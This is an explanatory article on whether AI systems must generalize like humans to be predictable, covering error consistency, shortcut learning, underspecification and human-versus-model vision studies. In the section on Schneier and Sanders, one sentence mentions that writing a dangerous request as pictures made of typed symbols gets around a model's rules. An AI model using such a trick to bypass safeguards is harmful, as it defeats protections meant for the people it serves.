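# Humanlike generalization and the predictability of AI behavior in new conditions

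## What is humanlike generalization, and why would predictability require it?

Generalization means applying what was learned from particular cases to new ones. A child who has seen a few dogs can recognize a breed she has never seen, and a computer program trained on a million labeled photographs can label a new one. A program's generalization is humanlike when it extends past cases the way a person would, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

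How a system generalizes matters to anyone who relies on it in untested conditions. On one view, a system that generalizes unlike people stays unpredictable there, however well it has scored on past tests, so predictable behavior requires humanlike generalization. On the opposing view, people can predict and contain the behavior of systems quite unlike themselves, as they do with ordinary tools.

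*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer et al., 2024) distinguishes three senses of "generalization": the process of forming a general rule from examples, the resulting rule or category, and the application of that rule to new data. People and statistical AI systems differ in all three. People form sparse concepts from a few examples and draw on causal knowledge, while statistical systems extract correlations from very large data sets and produce patterns and probability distributions.

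### Training data and what comes after

A machine-learning model gets its behavior from training data, a collection of examples that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's internal numbers. Developers usually set some examples aside at random and test the model on those. Because the split is random, the test examples statistically resemble the training examples, so a good score shows that the model can handle new examples of the same kind.

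Once a model is in use, the data it receives often differ from its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it can arise when a hospital buys a new scanner or fog settles on a road. Inputs that differ in kind from the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The main results in learning theory apply to new data from the same source as the training data. Ilievski and colleagues point out that no guarantees exist for OOD data in the general case.

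*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the pictures so that position no longer indicated category, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of appearance.

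At least three rules fit those training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Which rule a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same data equally well. Sources of this bias include a model's architecture, the loss function (the score that training is designed to improve), and the procedure for improving that score. Because of its architecture, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned the position rule. People have biases too, and typically sort the pictures by shape. Ilievski and colleagues attribute much of people's ability to learn from little data to common-sense expectations that come from evolution, experience or both.

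The star-and-moon network did generalize, but the rule it learned and applied to the new pictures was the wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same thing in full-sized image classifiers, which label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, although a person would see only a pattern.

### Three kinds of match

A model can be as accurate as people but get different items wrong. It can also get the same items wrong but use a different strategy, meaning that it uses different cues or combines them differently to reach an answer.

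Suppose two models are tested on 100 altered photographs, 50 of them blurred and 50 cluttered with extra objects. Model A gets 10 of the blurred photographs wrong, Model B gets 10 of the cluttered ones wrong, and neither makes any other errors. Both score 90%, as does a person who gets any 10 of the 100 wrong. But on the blurred photographs alone, A scores 80% and B scores 100%. If fog then blurs every new photograph for a week, a prediction of 90% accuracy will be too high for A and too low for B.

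Now suppose that the person missed the same 10 blurred photographs as A. The two now match in their mistakes as well as their accuracy, which researchers measure as error consistency, and the person's record becomes a fair guide to how A will do in fog. But they may still use different strategies. The person may recognize objects by their outlines and A by their surface textures, and blur may have obscured both cues in the same 10 photographs. If so, A would misidentify objects in new photographs that keep the outlines but swap the textures, while the person would still recognize them.

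Animal researchers met this problem long before computer scientists did. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The experimenters first thought the rats were seeing subtle differences in the walls' color, which was surprising because rats have only rudimentary color vision. Once the experimenters controlled for odor, the rats could no longer do it. The experimenters had made what Geirhos and colleagues call the "same strategy assumption", which treats humanlike performance as a sign of a humanlike strategy.

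### The argument in premises

The case for requiring humanlike generalization needs four premises. Each is open to evidence.

1. Accuracy under one shift does not fix a model's strategy, since different rules can earn the same score. The question that tests this is "Can equal accuracy hide different mistakes?"
2. Strategies that have agreed so far can part in the next condition. "Why does training success not fix what a model does in new conditions?" tests it, and covers shortcuts, the rules that work in training and on standard tests but fail when conditions change.
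3. People foresee the behavior of others by assuming a strategy like their own. "Can people foresee where a model will fail?" puts that to the test.
4. No other way of forecasting can stand in for that assumption. This is the business of "Can failures be predicted or caught when a model does not err like a person?"

The argument needs the premise about other ways of forecasting to show that predictability requires humanlike generalization, and that premise is the easiest one to leave unstated. Without it, the argument shows only that a model with a nonhuman strategy is liable to surprise people who expect it to behave as they would.

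The premise about how people predict one another has roots in the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes simulation theory, which holds that a person predicts someone else's solution to a problem by solving it herself and adjusting for evident differences such as skill. To guess whether a friend will get a crossword clue, she tries the clue and allows for the friend being better at crosswords. This adjustment doesn't help her predict model B, because she and B both score 90% and she sees no difference in skill to adjust for. She expects B to make mistakes on blurred photographs, as she does, but B makes them on cluttered ones.

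A rival account in psychology, called theory-theory, holds that people have an informal theory of how minds work and revise it as they get new evidence, much as scientists do. If this is closer to the truth, people could in principle develop a separate theory for a machine after enough exposure to it, and an unfamiliar strategy would make it hard to predict only at first. People do seem to start at a disadvantage. In *Human control redressed*, participants in a lunar lander game predicted an AI's landings less well than those of human players, a result consistent with either account.

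Reporting blurred and cluttered scores separately would make A's 80% in fog unsurprising, but this helps only with conditions that somebody thought to separate out. The argument behind the photograph example is about the remaining conditions, such as glare, a cracked lens or a kind of clutter that no tester imagined.

The premises so far concern recognition, where an answer is right or wrong. This leaves open whether they also hold for systems that pursue goals, and whether a safe system would need humanlike motives.

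### Predictable to whom?

A tide table makes the sea predictable to a sailor and leaves it mysterious to a child on the beach. Predictability, likewise, is how well a stated forecaster can say in advance what a system will do, and the forecaster may be a layperson, an expert or a statistical method. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this into a formula. In its simplest form, the unpredictability Q of a system is

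Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

where v is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), p̂ is the probability of success that a forecaster announces beforehand, S is a penalty for being wrong, and E is the average over cases. The minimum runs over all forecasters in some stated family with a stated budget of data and computing power. A common penalty is the Brier score, (p̂ − v)².

How predictable Model A is depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows only its overall score assigns every photograph a probability of 0.9 and gets an average penalty of 0.09. One who can also tell blur from clutter assigns 0.8 to blurred photographs and 1 to cluttered ones, which lowers the penalty to 0.08. The gain is small because this forecaster still can't tell which 10 of the blurred photographs the model will get wrong. A forecaster who could would have a penalty of zero.

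The formula does not include likeness to people. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all perform at 62.5% on average. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on fog. Predicting the success of two others requires knowing both conditions, and no simple rule predicts that of the last two. A car that fails only on winding roads might drive nothing like a person, but its owner could learn this and keep to straight roads. The formula does not measure quality either, so a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The paper therefore aims for both high performance and predictability, and looks for the range of conditions in which a system reliably succeeds. It also aims to forecast success or safety, which can be feasible even when forecasting the system's every move is not.

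A statistician can forecast a model's behavior from a table of past results without imagining herself in its place, which challenges the argument that predictability requires humanlike generalization. But those results come from conditions that someone has already tried, so a new condition can be a distribution shift for her forecasting method as well as for the model. The argument is strongest in those new conditions, and for laypeople who have no table of past results.

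### Requirement or useful aid

A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else, and people rely on it without hesitation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish alignment from clarity. Alignment here means the fit between what a tool can do and what its user expected beforehand, while clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are roughly right can generalize from a few observations. Clarity can also come from long experience or from a pattern of failure that is easy to notice.

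Their experiment was designed to show that unhumanlike errors put people off. Each of 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Bids fell as errors increased, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams mattered much less. Participants who had seen the tool fail at easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen it fail at hard ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

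The result is evidence against the idea that people avoid a tool merely because it fails where a human wouldn't. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because the experiment measured what people would pay rather than how accurately they forecast new failures, and Anthis and colleagues expected both error patterns to be about equally easy to notice. A tool whose strange error pattern was also hard to learn would be a harder test.

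Likeness to people may be useful even where it is not strictly necessary. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a method for reorganizing a vision model's internal representations to be more like people's, and says that this can make the model more robust and reliable. If so, humanlikeness is one way to make behavior dependable, though there may be others. But it is not always the goal, because in medicine and other safety-critical work, as Geirhos and colleagues note, people may want a system that performs better than humans. A system that reproduced a radiologist's oversights would not provide that improvement.

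### Safeguards built for human mistakes

Unfamiliar mistakes are also harder to catch. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe precautions that institutions already take against human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, because dealers make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery and count the instruments so that none is left inside. Bookkeepers enter everything twice. These precautions suit human mistakes, which occur mostly at the edges of what a person knows, cluster by topic, increase with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. For example, people who struggle with one part of calculus tend to struggle with the rest and to admit it.

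According to Schneier and Sanders, the errors of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, occur seemingly at random across subjects, and obvious falsehoods are worded as confidently as truths. A reviewer who checks only the difficult parts of a document, which is sensible with a human author, could miss an absurdity in an easy part.

Schneier and Sanders suggest two ways to deal with AI mistakes that are unlike people's. Engineers can try to build models that make more humanlike mistakes, for example by penalizing unintelligible errors more heavily when training on human ratings. They can also design safeguards for the mistakes that machines actually make, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human expert would not tolerate. Only the first approach needs humanlike generalization, so the essay supports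 the view that unhumanlike mistakes cause trouble, but not that making models more humanlike is the only solution.

The essay argues from examples rather than measurements, and it probably overstates how randomly AI errors are scattered. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that people's judgments of a question's difficulty are a good predictor of how language models perform on it. Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that models resemble people in some ways. Rewording a question changes a model's answer, as it changes people's answers in opinion polls, and some tricks for getting around a model's rules are the ones con artists use on people. Other tricks that work on models would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed symbols.

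### Whether the process has to match

Ilievski and colleagues reject part of the claim. They write that for people and AI systems to team up effectively, it is enough for the model's output to fit human concepts, even if the model generalizes by a different process. A difference between the partners can be a reason to form a team. The person who misses 10 blurred photographs gains nothing from a partner that misses the same 10. Model B gets all of those right, so together they could reach 100% if somebody knows whose answer to trust on each photograph. Real teams have trouble with such judgments, and Ilievski and colleagues report that in many domains teams still do worse than the best person or the best model working alone.

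How far Ilievski and colleagues' position differs from the claim depends on where the model's results have to match people's. If they only have to match in conditions already tried, the model may still differ from people in a new one, and a surprise is as likely as before. If they have to match in every condition, including untried ones, then the model generalizes as people do in everything except its inner workings, and humanlike generalization requires little more than that. The paper does not specify which is meant, and it is a perspective paper that offers the point as a judgment, without an experiment of its own.

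Ilievski and colleagues argue that matching outputs is not enough when a person and a model need to correct a disagreement. Suppose a model predicts one type of tumor and the doctor diagnoses another. The outputs alone show that the two disagree, but not who is wrong or why. Ilievski and colleagues hold that to correct the disagreement, the two have to work together at the level of process, through shared concepts and relations, so that the doctor can follow how the model reached its answer and the model can retain the correction.

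## Can equal accuracy hide different mistakes?

Models A and B in the photograph example both scored 90% but had no mistakes in common. To find out whether real models differ from people in this way, researchers have to show both the same images and record which ones each gets right, because overall scores leave this out. David Green, who studied hearing, argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli, not only their average responses. He also expected accuracy to become a poor measure of models as they improved. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied his idea to image recognition with a measure called error consistency.

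### Counting shared mistakes

Error consistency is how far two systems are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The calculation ignores which labels the systems chose and uses only whether each answer was right. Let c_obs be the share of images on which the two match, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate systems will often match by luck. The share of matches to expect if their errors were unrelated is

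c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

where p1 and p2 are the two accuracies. The first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the two systems miss exactly the same images, 0 means they match as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they match less often than that.

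Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 images right. Then c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If they share 15 of their 20 errors, each has 5 errors of its own, so they match on 90 images and κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. If they share only 4 errors, they match on 68 images and κ is 0. Four shared errors is the number expected by chance, because each system would miss 20% of the 20 images the other gets wrong. With no shared errors, κ would be −0.25, the lowest value possible at that accuracy.

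*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if one system copies the other's result on some fraction of the images and performs independently at the same accuracy on the rest, κ equals the fraction copied. The systems with 15 shared errors therefore match as often as if one had copied the other on 69% of the images.

This reading does not hold when the accuracies differ. A person who scores 90% and a model that scores 60% must differ in correctness on at least 30 of 100 images, so κ cannot exceed 0.29 even if the model misses everything the person misses. If either scores 100%, κ is 0 regardless of which images the other misses.

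### The same wrong label, and how well people agree

Two systems can miss the same photograph of a cat because one labels it a dog and the other a bottle. Error consistency counts that as a match. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses misclassification agreement, which measures how often two systems give the same wrong label on the images both got wrong. It applies the same kind of correction for chance, with the expected agreement based on how often each system uses each label. If the two systems above gave the same wrong label on 9 of their 15 shared errors, and chance would produce 10% agreement, their misclassification agreement would be (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.56. A high value suggests that the images contain misleading features, such as a blurred cat's outline that resembles a dog's.

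Interpreting either measure requires knowing how much people agree with one another. People get tired, guess and notice different things, so two people don't miss exactly the same images. Their agreement is called the human-to-human ceiling, and it is the benchmark for agreement between a model and a person. In one of the 2020 experiments, the ceiling was a κ of 0.331. A model with a κ of 0.3 in that experiment would have agreed with people nearly as much as they agreed with one another, even though 0.3 looks low on a scale that runs to 1.

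### From early networks to image generators

The 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labeled photographs. The human data came from earlier experiments in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. Some images were line drawings, some were silhouettes, and 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

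On the mixed images, the standard network ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.068 with people, about a fifth of the κ between people. Newer designs did no better. CORnet-S, which its developers had modeled on the primate visual system and called the best existing model of it, reached 0.066. The older AlexNet, from 2012, reached 0.080. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made more humanlike errors on the silhouettes, but not on the mixed images or the line drawings.

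The networks' errors overlapped with one another far more than with people's, and more than people's errors overlapped with each other. The highest κ, 0.793, was between a network with 18 layers and a differently connected one with 121. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 reached 0.711. The networks may have made similar errors partly because they had all learned from the same photographs. Another network's errors would have been a much better guide to a network's mistakes than a person's errors.

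In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They tested 52 models and collected 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including blurred, noisy, rotated and low-contrast ones. Several people saw each image, so agreement between people can serve as a ceiling for agreement between people and models.

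By then the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the test sets. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second before a noise pattern replaced it, so they might have done better with more time. But the models still made different errors from people, and most models still made similar errors to one another. More training data made the models' errors more like people's on some test sets, but not all. The training sets ranged from about a million images to about a billion.

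Some changes made models more humanlike in one respect and less so in another. Networks trained to resist images designed to fool them relied more on shape, as people do, but rotating an image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

A different kind of model made errors more like those of humans. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) took programs that create pictures from text, which had not been trained to classify anything, and turned them into classifiers. For image generators such as Google's Imagen, the method adds noise to a test image and has the program reconstruct it once for each category, with prompts such as "a bad photo of a dog". The answer is the category whose reconstruction is closest to the original.

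On the 17 sets from 2021, Imagen was right 71% of the time and had an average κ of 0.31 with people, the highest recorded until then. ViT-22B, a very large conventional model, was more accurate at 80% but had a κ of only 0.26. Two other conventional models scored 56% and 73% but both had a κ of 0.21, so the more accurate one's errors were no closer to people's.

Imagen was still well below the human-to-human ceiling, and its average hid large differences between conditions. It was about as good as people on blurred images but much worse on rotated images and on images filtered to leave only fine detail. A person who trusted it because of its average κ would not have expected it to do so much worse than people on a photograph taken sideways.

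### Better than people on unfamiliar distortions

The models trained on web images had an advantage in these tests, because the web is full of blurry and badly compressed pictures. A high score on blur could mean that a model generalizes well or just that it has seen a lot of blur. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear even in a huge web collection. For example, they rebuilt images as mosaics of smaller pictures, redrew them as bent vertical lines and covered them with geometric shapes. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 responses from 19 people. Each person saw each image for 2.5 seconds, so the models were no longer compared with people who had only glimpsed the images.

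The best model, EVA-G, averaged 67.5% accuracy across the six distortions. The best human results averaged 55.2%, and the average person scored 47.0%. EVA-G's lead came from three of the distortions.

| Distortion | Best human result | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Digital glitches | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 63.4% | 97.2% |
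| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Two general-purpose chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

The study also measured how well the models' errors matched people's. This agreement (κ) ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the text, but from 0.15 to 0.45 in an appendix chart. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate than people without becoming more like them, and that a higher score on such images is now a sign of a less humanlike model. They suspect that the models use the background, though the study did not test which cues the models used. At the highest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still name it correctly, presumably from what remains visible around it.

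The κ values are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. Each person saw a fresh set of images, so each image had only one human response and agreement between people could not be calculated. A κ of 0.4 might be far below the agreement between two people on these images or close to it. The difference in accuracy also limits κ. On the checkerboard images, EVA-G was right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%. With those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.06, even if the model's few errors all fall on images that people also miss. The low κ would then result from the model's higher accuracy and be little evidence about its strategy.

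The models' strong scores on distortions they had probably never encountered support the view that a system can handle unfamiliar conditions without being humanlike. But good performance on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to which distortions a particular model could handle. Two models that scored 88.3% and 87.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 55.4% and 11.8% on the geometric shapes. On the stickers, the second model did better, scoring 43.8% to the first's 22.4%.

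### Comparing people and models at equal difficulty

Studies of altered images usually average over many kinds and strengths of distortion, which mixes images that people find easy with images that nobody can recognize. The strengths of different distortions are also hard to compare, since no obvious amount of blur equals a given loss of contrast. Xu and colleagues built a common scale based on how hard people find each distortion. They tested 31 models, using the human responses that the 2021 study had collected for 14 of its 17 image sets.

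They first convert each person's accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out scores that crowd together near 100%. The difficulty score of a distortion is then

Δ = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / (standard deviation on undistorted images)

On undistorted images, the mean log-odds were 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced people to 50% correct, where the log-odds are 0, would score (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. Distortions that look nothing alike can get similar scores. For example, one setting of blur is about as hard for people as one setting of a filter that keeps only fine detail.

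When Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores, the distortions fell into four groups, or regimes:

- Reference: undistorted images and ones so lightly distorted that people hardly notice.
- Near-OOD: images on which people's accuracy drops moderately.
- Far-OOD: images on which it drops a lot, but people still do better than chance.
- Extreme-OOD: images on which people do no better than guessing among the 16 categories.

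In these names, "OOD" refers to difficulty for people, since nobody can list everything a person has ever seen.

How much people agreed with one another depended on the regime. In near-OOD, they tended to miss the same images and often chose the same wrong label, as if something in the images had led them to it. In far-OOD, they still missed many of the same images but were less likely to choose the same wrong label. In extreme-OOD, they barely agreed at all, and Xu and colleagues excluded those images from the comparison with models. They also found that which categories people confused with each other depended much more on how hard a distortion was than on its type.

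The 31 models belonged to three families: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate; and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that, on this combined measure, the model matched people as closely as people matched each other.

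On mildly distorted (near-OOD) images, vision transformers were less humanlike than vision-language models and convolutional networks, even though they were often the most accurate. On far-OOD images, vision transformers and vision-language models were about equally humanlike, and both were more so than convolutional networks. (The paper's introduction swaps the convolutional networks and transformers, but its results and abstract support the order given here.)

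The convolutional networks most clearly lost their likeness to people. Their mistakes resembled people's on mildly distorted images, but under heavy blur and heavy noise their κ with people fell almost to zero. The formula could explain part of that fall, since a model that gets nearly everything wrong has a κ near zero whatever its strategy. But in far-OOD the convolutional networks also had very low misclassification agreement, which considers only the images that both got wrong, so their wrong answers no longer resembled people's. It would have been a mistake to expect the likeness seen on light distortions to continue. According to the argument for humanlike generalization, this can happen when two strategies have agreed only in the conditions tested so far.

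Xu and colleagues conclude that no model comes close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with each other. The support for this is strongest in error consistency, where pairs of people scored higher than almost every model. In the choice of wrong labels, several models came close to the human level in near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) conditions, so the same misleading cues can fool a model and a person. The study included no large multimodal chatbots, so the conclusion may not extend to them.

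The paper also claims that a model with humanlike errors is more predictable and trustworthy in use. That is plausible, but nobody in the study was asked to predict a model's mistakes.

### How firm the numbers are

Accurate systems make few errors, so a single shared error can change their error consistency (κ) substantially. If a person and a model both score 96% on 100 ordinary photographs, each makes four errors, and one more shared error raises κ by 0.26. That is nearly the whole gap between ResNet-50 and people in the 2020 experiment.

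Using more images reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of systems and calculated 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with the data. With 400 images, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. They recommend testing each system on at least 1,000 images, distorted enough to bring accuracy to about 75%.

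They also reanalyzed the 2021 results for all 52 models. To see how much the results depended on the particular images, they resampled the recorded responses 10,000 times and recalculated the results each time. People remained more consistent with each other than with the models. The order of the models was much less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behavior, any of the models ranked second to tenth could have been second. Small differences, such as that between Imagen's 0.31 and another model's 0.28, therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between models and people is probably real.

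Repeated sampling cannot correct for unequal accuracy, though. Klein and colleagues point out that many comparisons in the 2021 data pair a person with a model that is far more or far less accurate. Two people usually have similar scores, so their κ would tend to be higher even if strategy made no difference. It is unclear how much of the gap between human-human and human-model κ comes from unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues' formula implies that the mismatch would reduce κ by about a fifth for the 2020 silhouettes, where people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. The reduction would be more than half for a person at 90% and a model at 60%. Klein and colleagues propose choosing images that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the fraction of copied responses whatever the model's accuracy.

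The studies are also not fully independent, because the 2023 work on image generators, the 2025 reanalysis and the 2026 difficulty scale all use the human responses from 2021, with about four to six people for each type of distortion. If those people were unusual, all three studies would be affected. LAION-C has new human data but no ceiling.

### From shared errors to shared strategies

Even a perfectly measured κ is only indirect evidence about strategy. A high value can arise when different strategies fail on the same images, as with the blurred photographs. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two computer programs that sort a list by different procedures but always produce the same result. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems share a strategy. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be why convolutional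 networks looked humanlike in near-OOD, since shape and texture usually point to the same object until a distortion separates them.

A low κ can mislead too, because two systems with the same strategy can make different random slips. Suppose two people recognize objects the same way. Both are right on 60 of 100 images, where the object is clear. On the other 40, they narrow it down to two categories and guess. Each person will average 80% correct, and they will both be right or both be wrong on about 80 images, so κ will be about 0.38. That is close to the 0.331 that real people reached on the mixed images. If the slips were completely random, and no image was harder than any other, κ would be zero despite the identical strategy. People's agreement with each other therefore matters as a ceiling. If it is low because they guess a lot, a model cannot be expected to do much better.

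Because of these problems, some researchers test cues directly by changing an image and seeing how the answer changes. This also works for models that now make too few errors for κ to be useful. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models from 2017 to 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, by asking them to describe 200 scenes, half of them film stills of complicated social situations. The recent models' descriptions were about as accurate as the best human ones, and the models almost never overlooked, misidentified or invented objects.

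Murlidaran and Eckstein tested which parts of a scene the descriptions depended on by covering about a third of each image at a time, in three different positions, and comparing the new descriptions with the original ones. If covering the left side changed people's descriptions most but covering the right side changed the model's most, people and the model were relying on different parts of the scene. This was the only kind of difference from people that the recent models still showed, and they showed it only occasionally. Because the test used just three positions per image, it could detect only large differences in which parts people and models relied on.

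## Why does training success not fix what a model does in new conditions?

Covering parts of an image can show which cues a model uses, but not why it came to use them. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from elephants using 1,000 photographs. Every cat in them has a cat's outline and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's outline and wrinkled skin. A rule based on shape and a rule based on texture would each get all 1,000 right. But on any image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the shape rule gives "cat" and the texture rule gives "elephant".

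Mixtures of the two rules fit the photographs equally well. Let s be 1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's, and let t be 1 for fur and −1 for wrinkled skin. The network answers "cat" whenever

w·s + (1 − w)·t

is above zero, where w is the weight on shape, between 0 and 1. In the training photographs s and t are always equal, so the sum is s whatever w is. When the cues conflict, t = −s and the sum becomes (2w − 1)·s. The answer now depends on whether w is more than one half, and the photographs contain no information about that. A million more of the same kind would not add any.

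The learner's inductive bias determines w. If w starts at 0.3, the network classifies every photograph correctly, so it has no errors to correct and remains a texture classifier. If w starts at 0.7, it remains a shape classifier for the same reason. A few photographs in which shape and texture conflict would favor the shape rule only weakly, because with ten of them among the thousand, the texture rule would still score 99%.

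### How shortcuts arise

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn into levels by the range of conditions in which each rule works. The star-and-moon pictures, in which position revealed the category, can illustrate every level.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures with positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
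| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorize each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Sort by position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Sort by shape | Works | Works | Works |

Sorting by position is the shortcut, and sorting by shape is the rule people intend, but nothing in the training pictures singles out shape.

A model can learn a shortcut only if some other feature in the training data tends to accompany the right answer. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can do well on photographs of cows by detecting grass, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others,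 the network could score reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia.

Training a network to separate categories rewards it for using any cue that works, so it can learn to tell elephants from cats by their skin without learning that elephants have trunks. The most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training procedure also favors simple functions. A function that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person, as the star-and-moon network's reliance on position shows.

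Ordinary tests miss shortcuts because randomly splitting the data into training and test sets preserves them. If 95% of the cows in a collection stand on grass, so will about 95% of the cows in a random tenth of it, and a model that identifies cows by the grass will pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues compare such a model to Bob, a student who memorizes a chapter on Hannibal and does well on a multiple-choice exam. His classmate Alice, who tried to understand the history, struggles to remember how many elephants Hannibal had. Bob gets the better grade, and only a different kind of exam, such as an essay, would show that he memorized the chapter without understanding it.

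Geirhos and colleagues want tests under changed conditions to become standard. Such tests can expose a shortcut only if they change the cue the shortcut relies on. For example, photos of cows on a beach can expose a network that identifies cows by the grass around them, but not one that identifies them by their ear tags.

### Many models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way often behave differently in new conditions. This implies that the data alone doesn't determine which shortcuts a network takes. Underspecification means that many different models do equally well on the available data but differ elsewhere.

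D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data lead every model to the same mistake. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have reflected things the doctors knew and the photographs didn't show, so a network needed them to get the best possible score, and retraining would not have helped. With underspecification, a model with the right rule could score just as well as the others, but nothing in the training process favors it.

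An epidemic forecast shows how this can happen without any neural network. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on a disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at a rate of

β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal the difference but neither number by itself. Suppose the growth rate is 0.25 per day. The disease could have a β of 1.25 and an infectious period of one day, or a β of 0.3 and an infectious period of 20 days. Both versions fit the early counts. But the model's equations imply that, at the peak, about 2% of the population will be infected at once if the period is one day, and about 53% if it is 20 days. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

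Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as how the virus develops in patients, to help determine D. Supplying this missing fact makes the forecast more reliable, even though the model still reasons nothing like a person. This counts against the idea that only humanlike generalization can make behavior in new conditions predictable. But the remedy requires knowing which fact is missing, which is much harder with a network that has millions of adjustable numbers than with a model that has two.

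### Changing the random seed

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the initial values of its internal numbers and the order of the training examples. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices. Retraining with a different seed therefore gives another model that the same process could just as easily have produced.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of Big Transfer, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of images, varying only the random choices in the last stage of training. They tested all the versions on artificially distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across versions in percentage points.

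| Images | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
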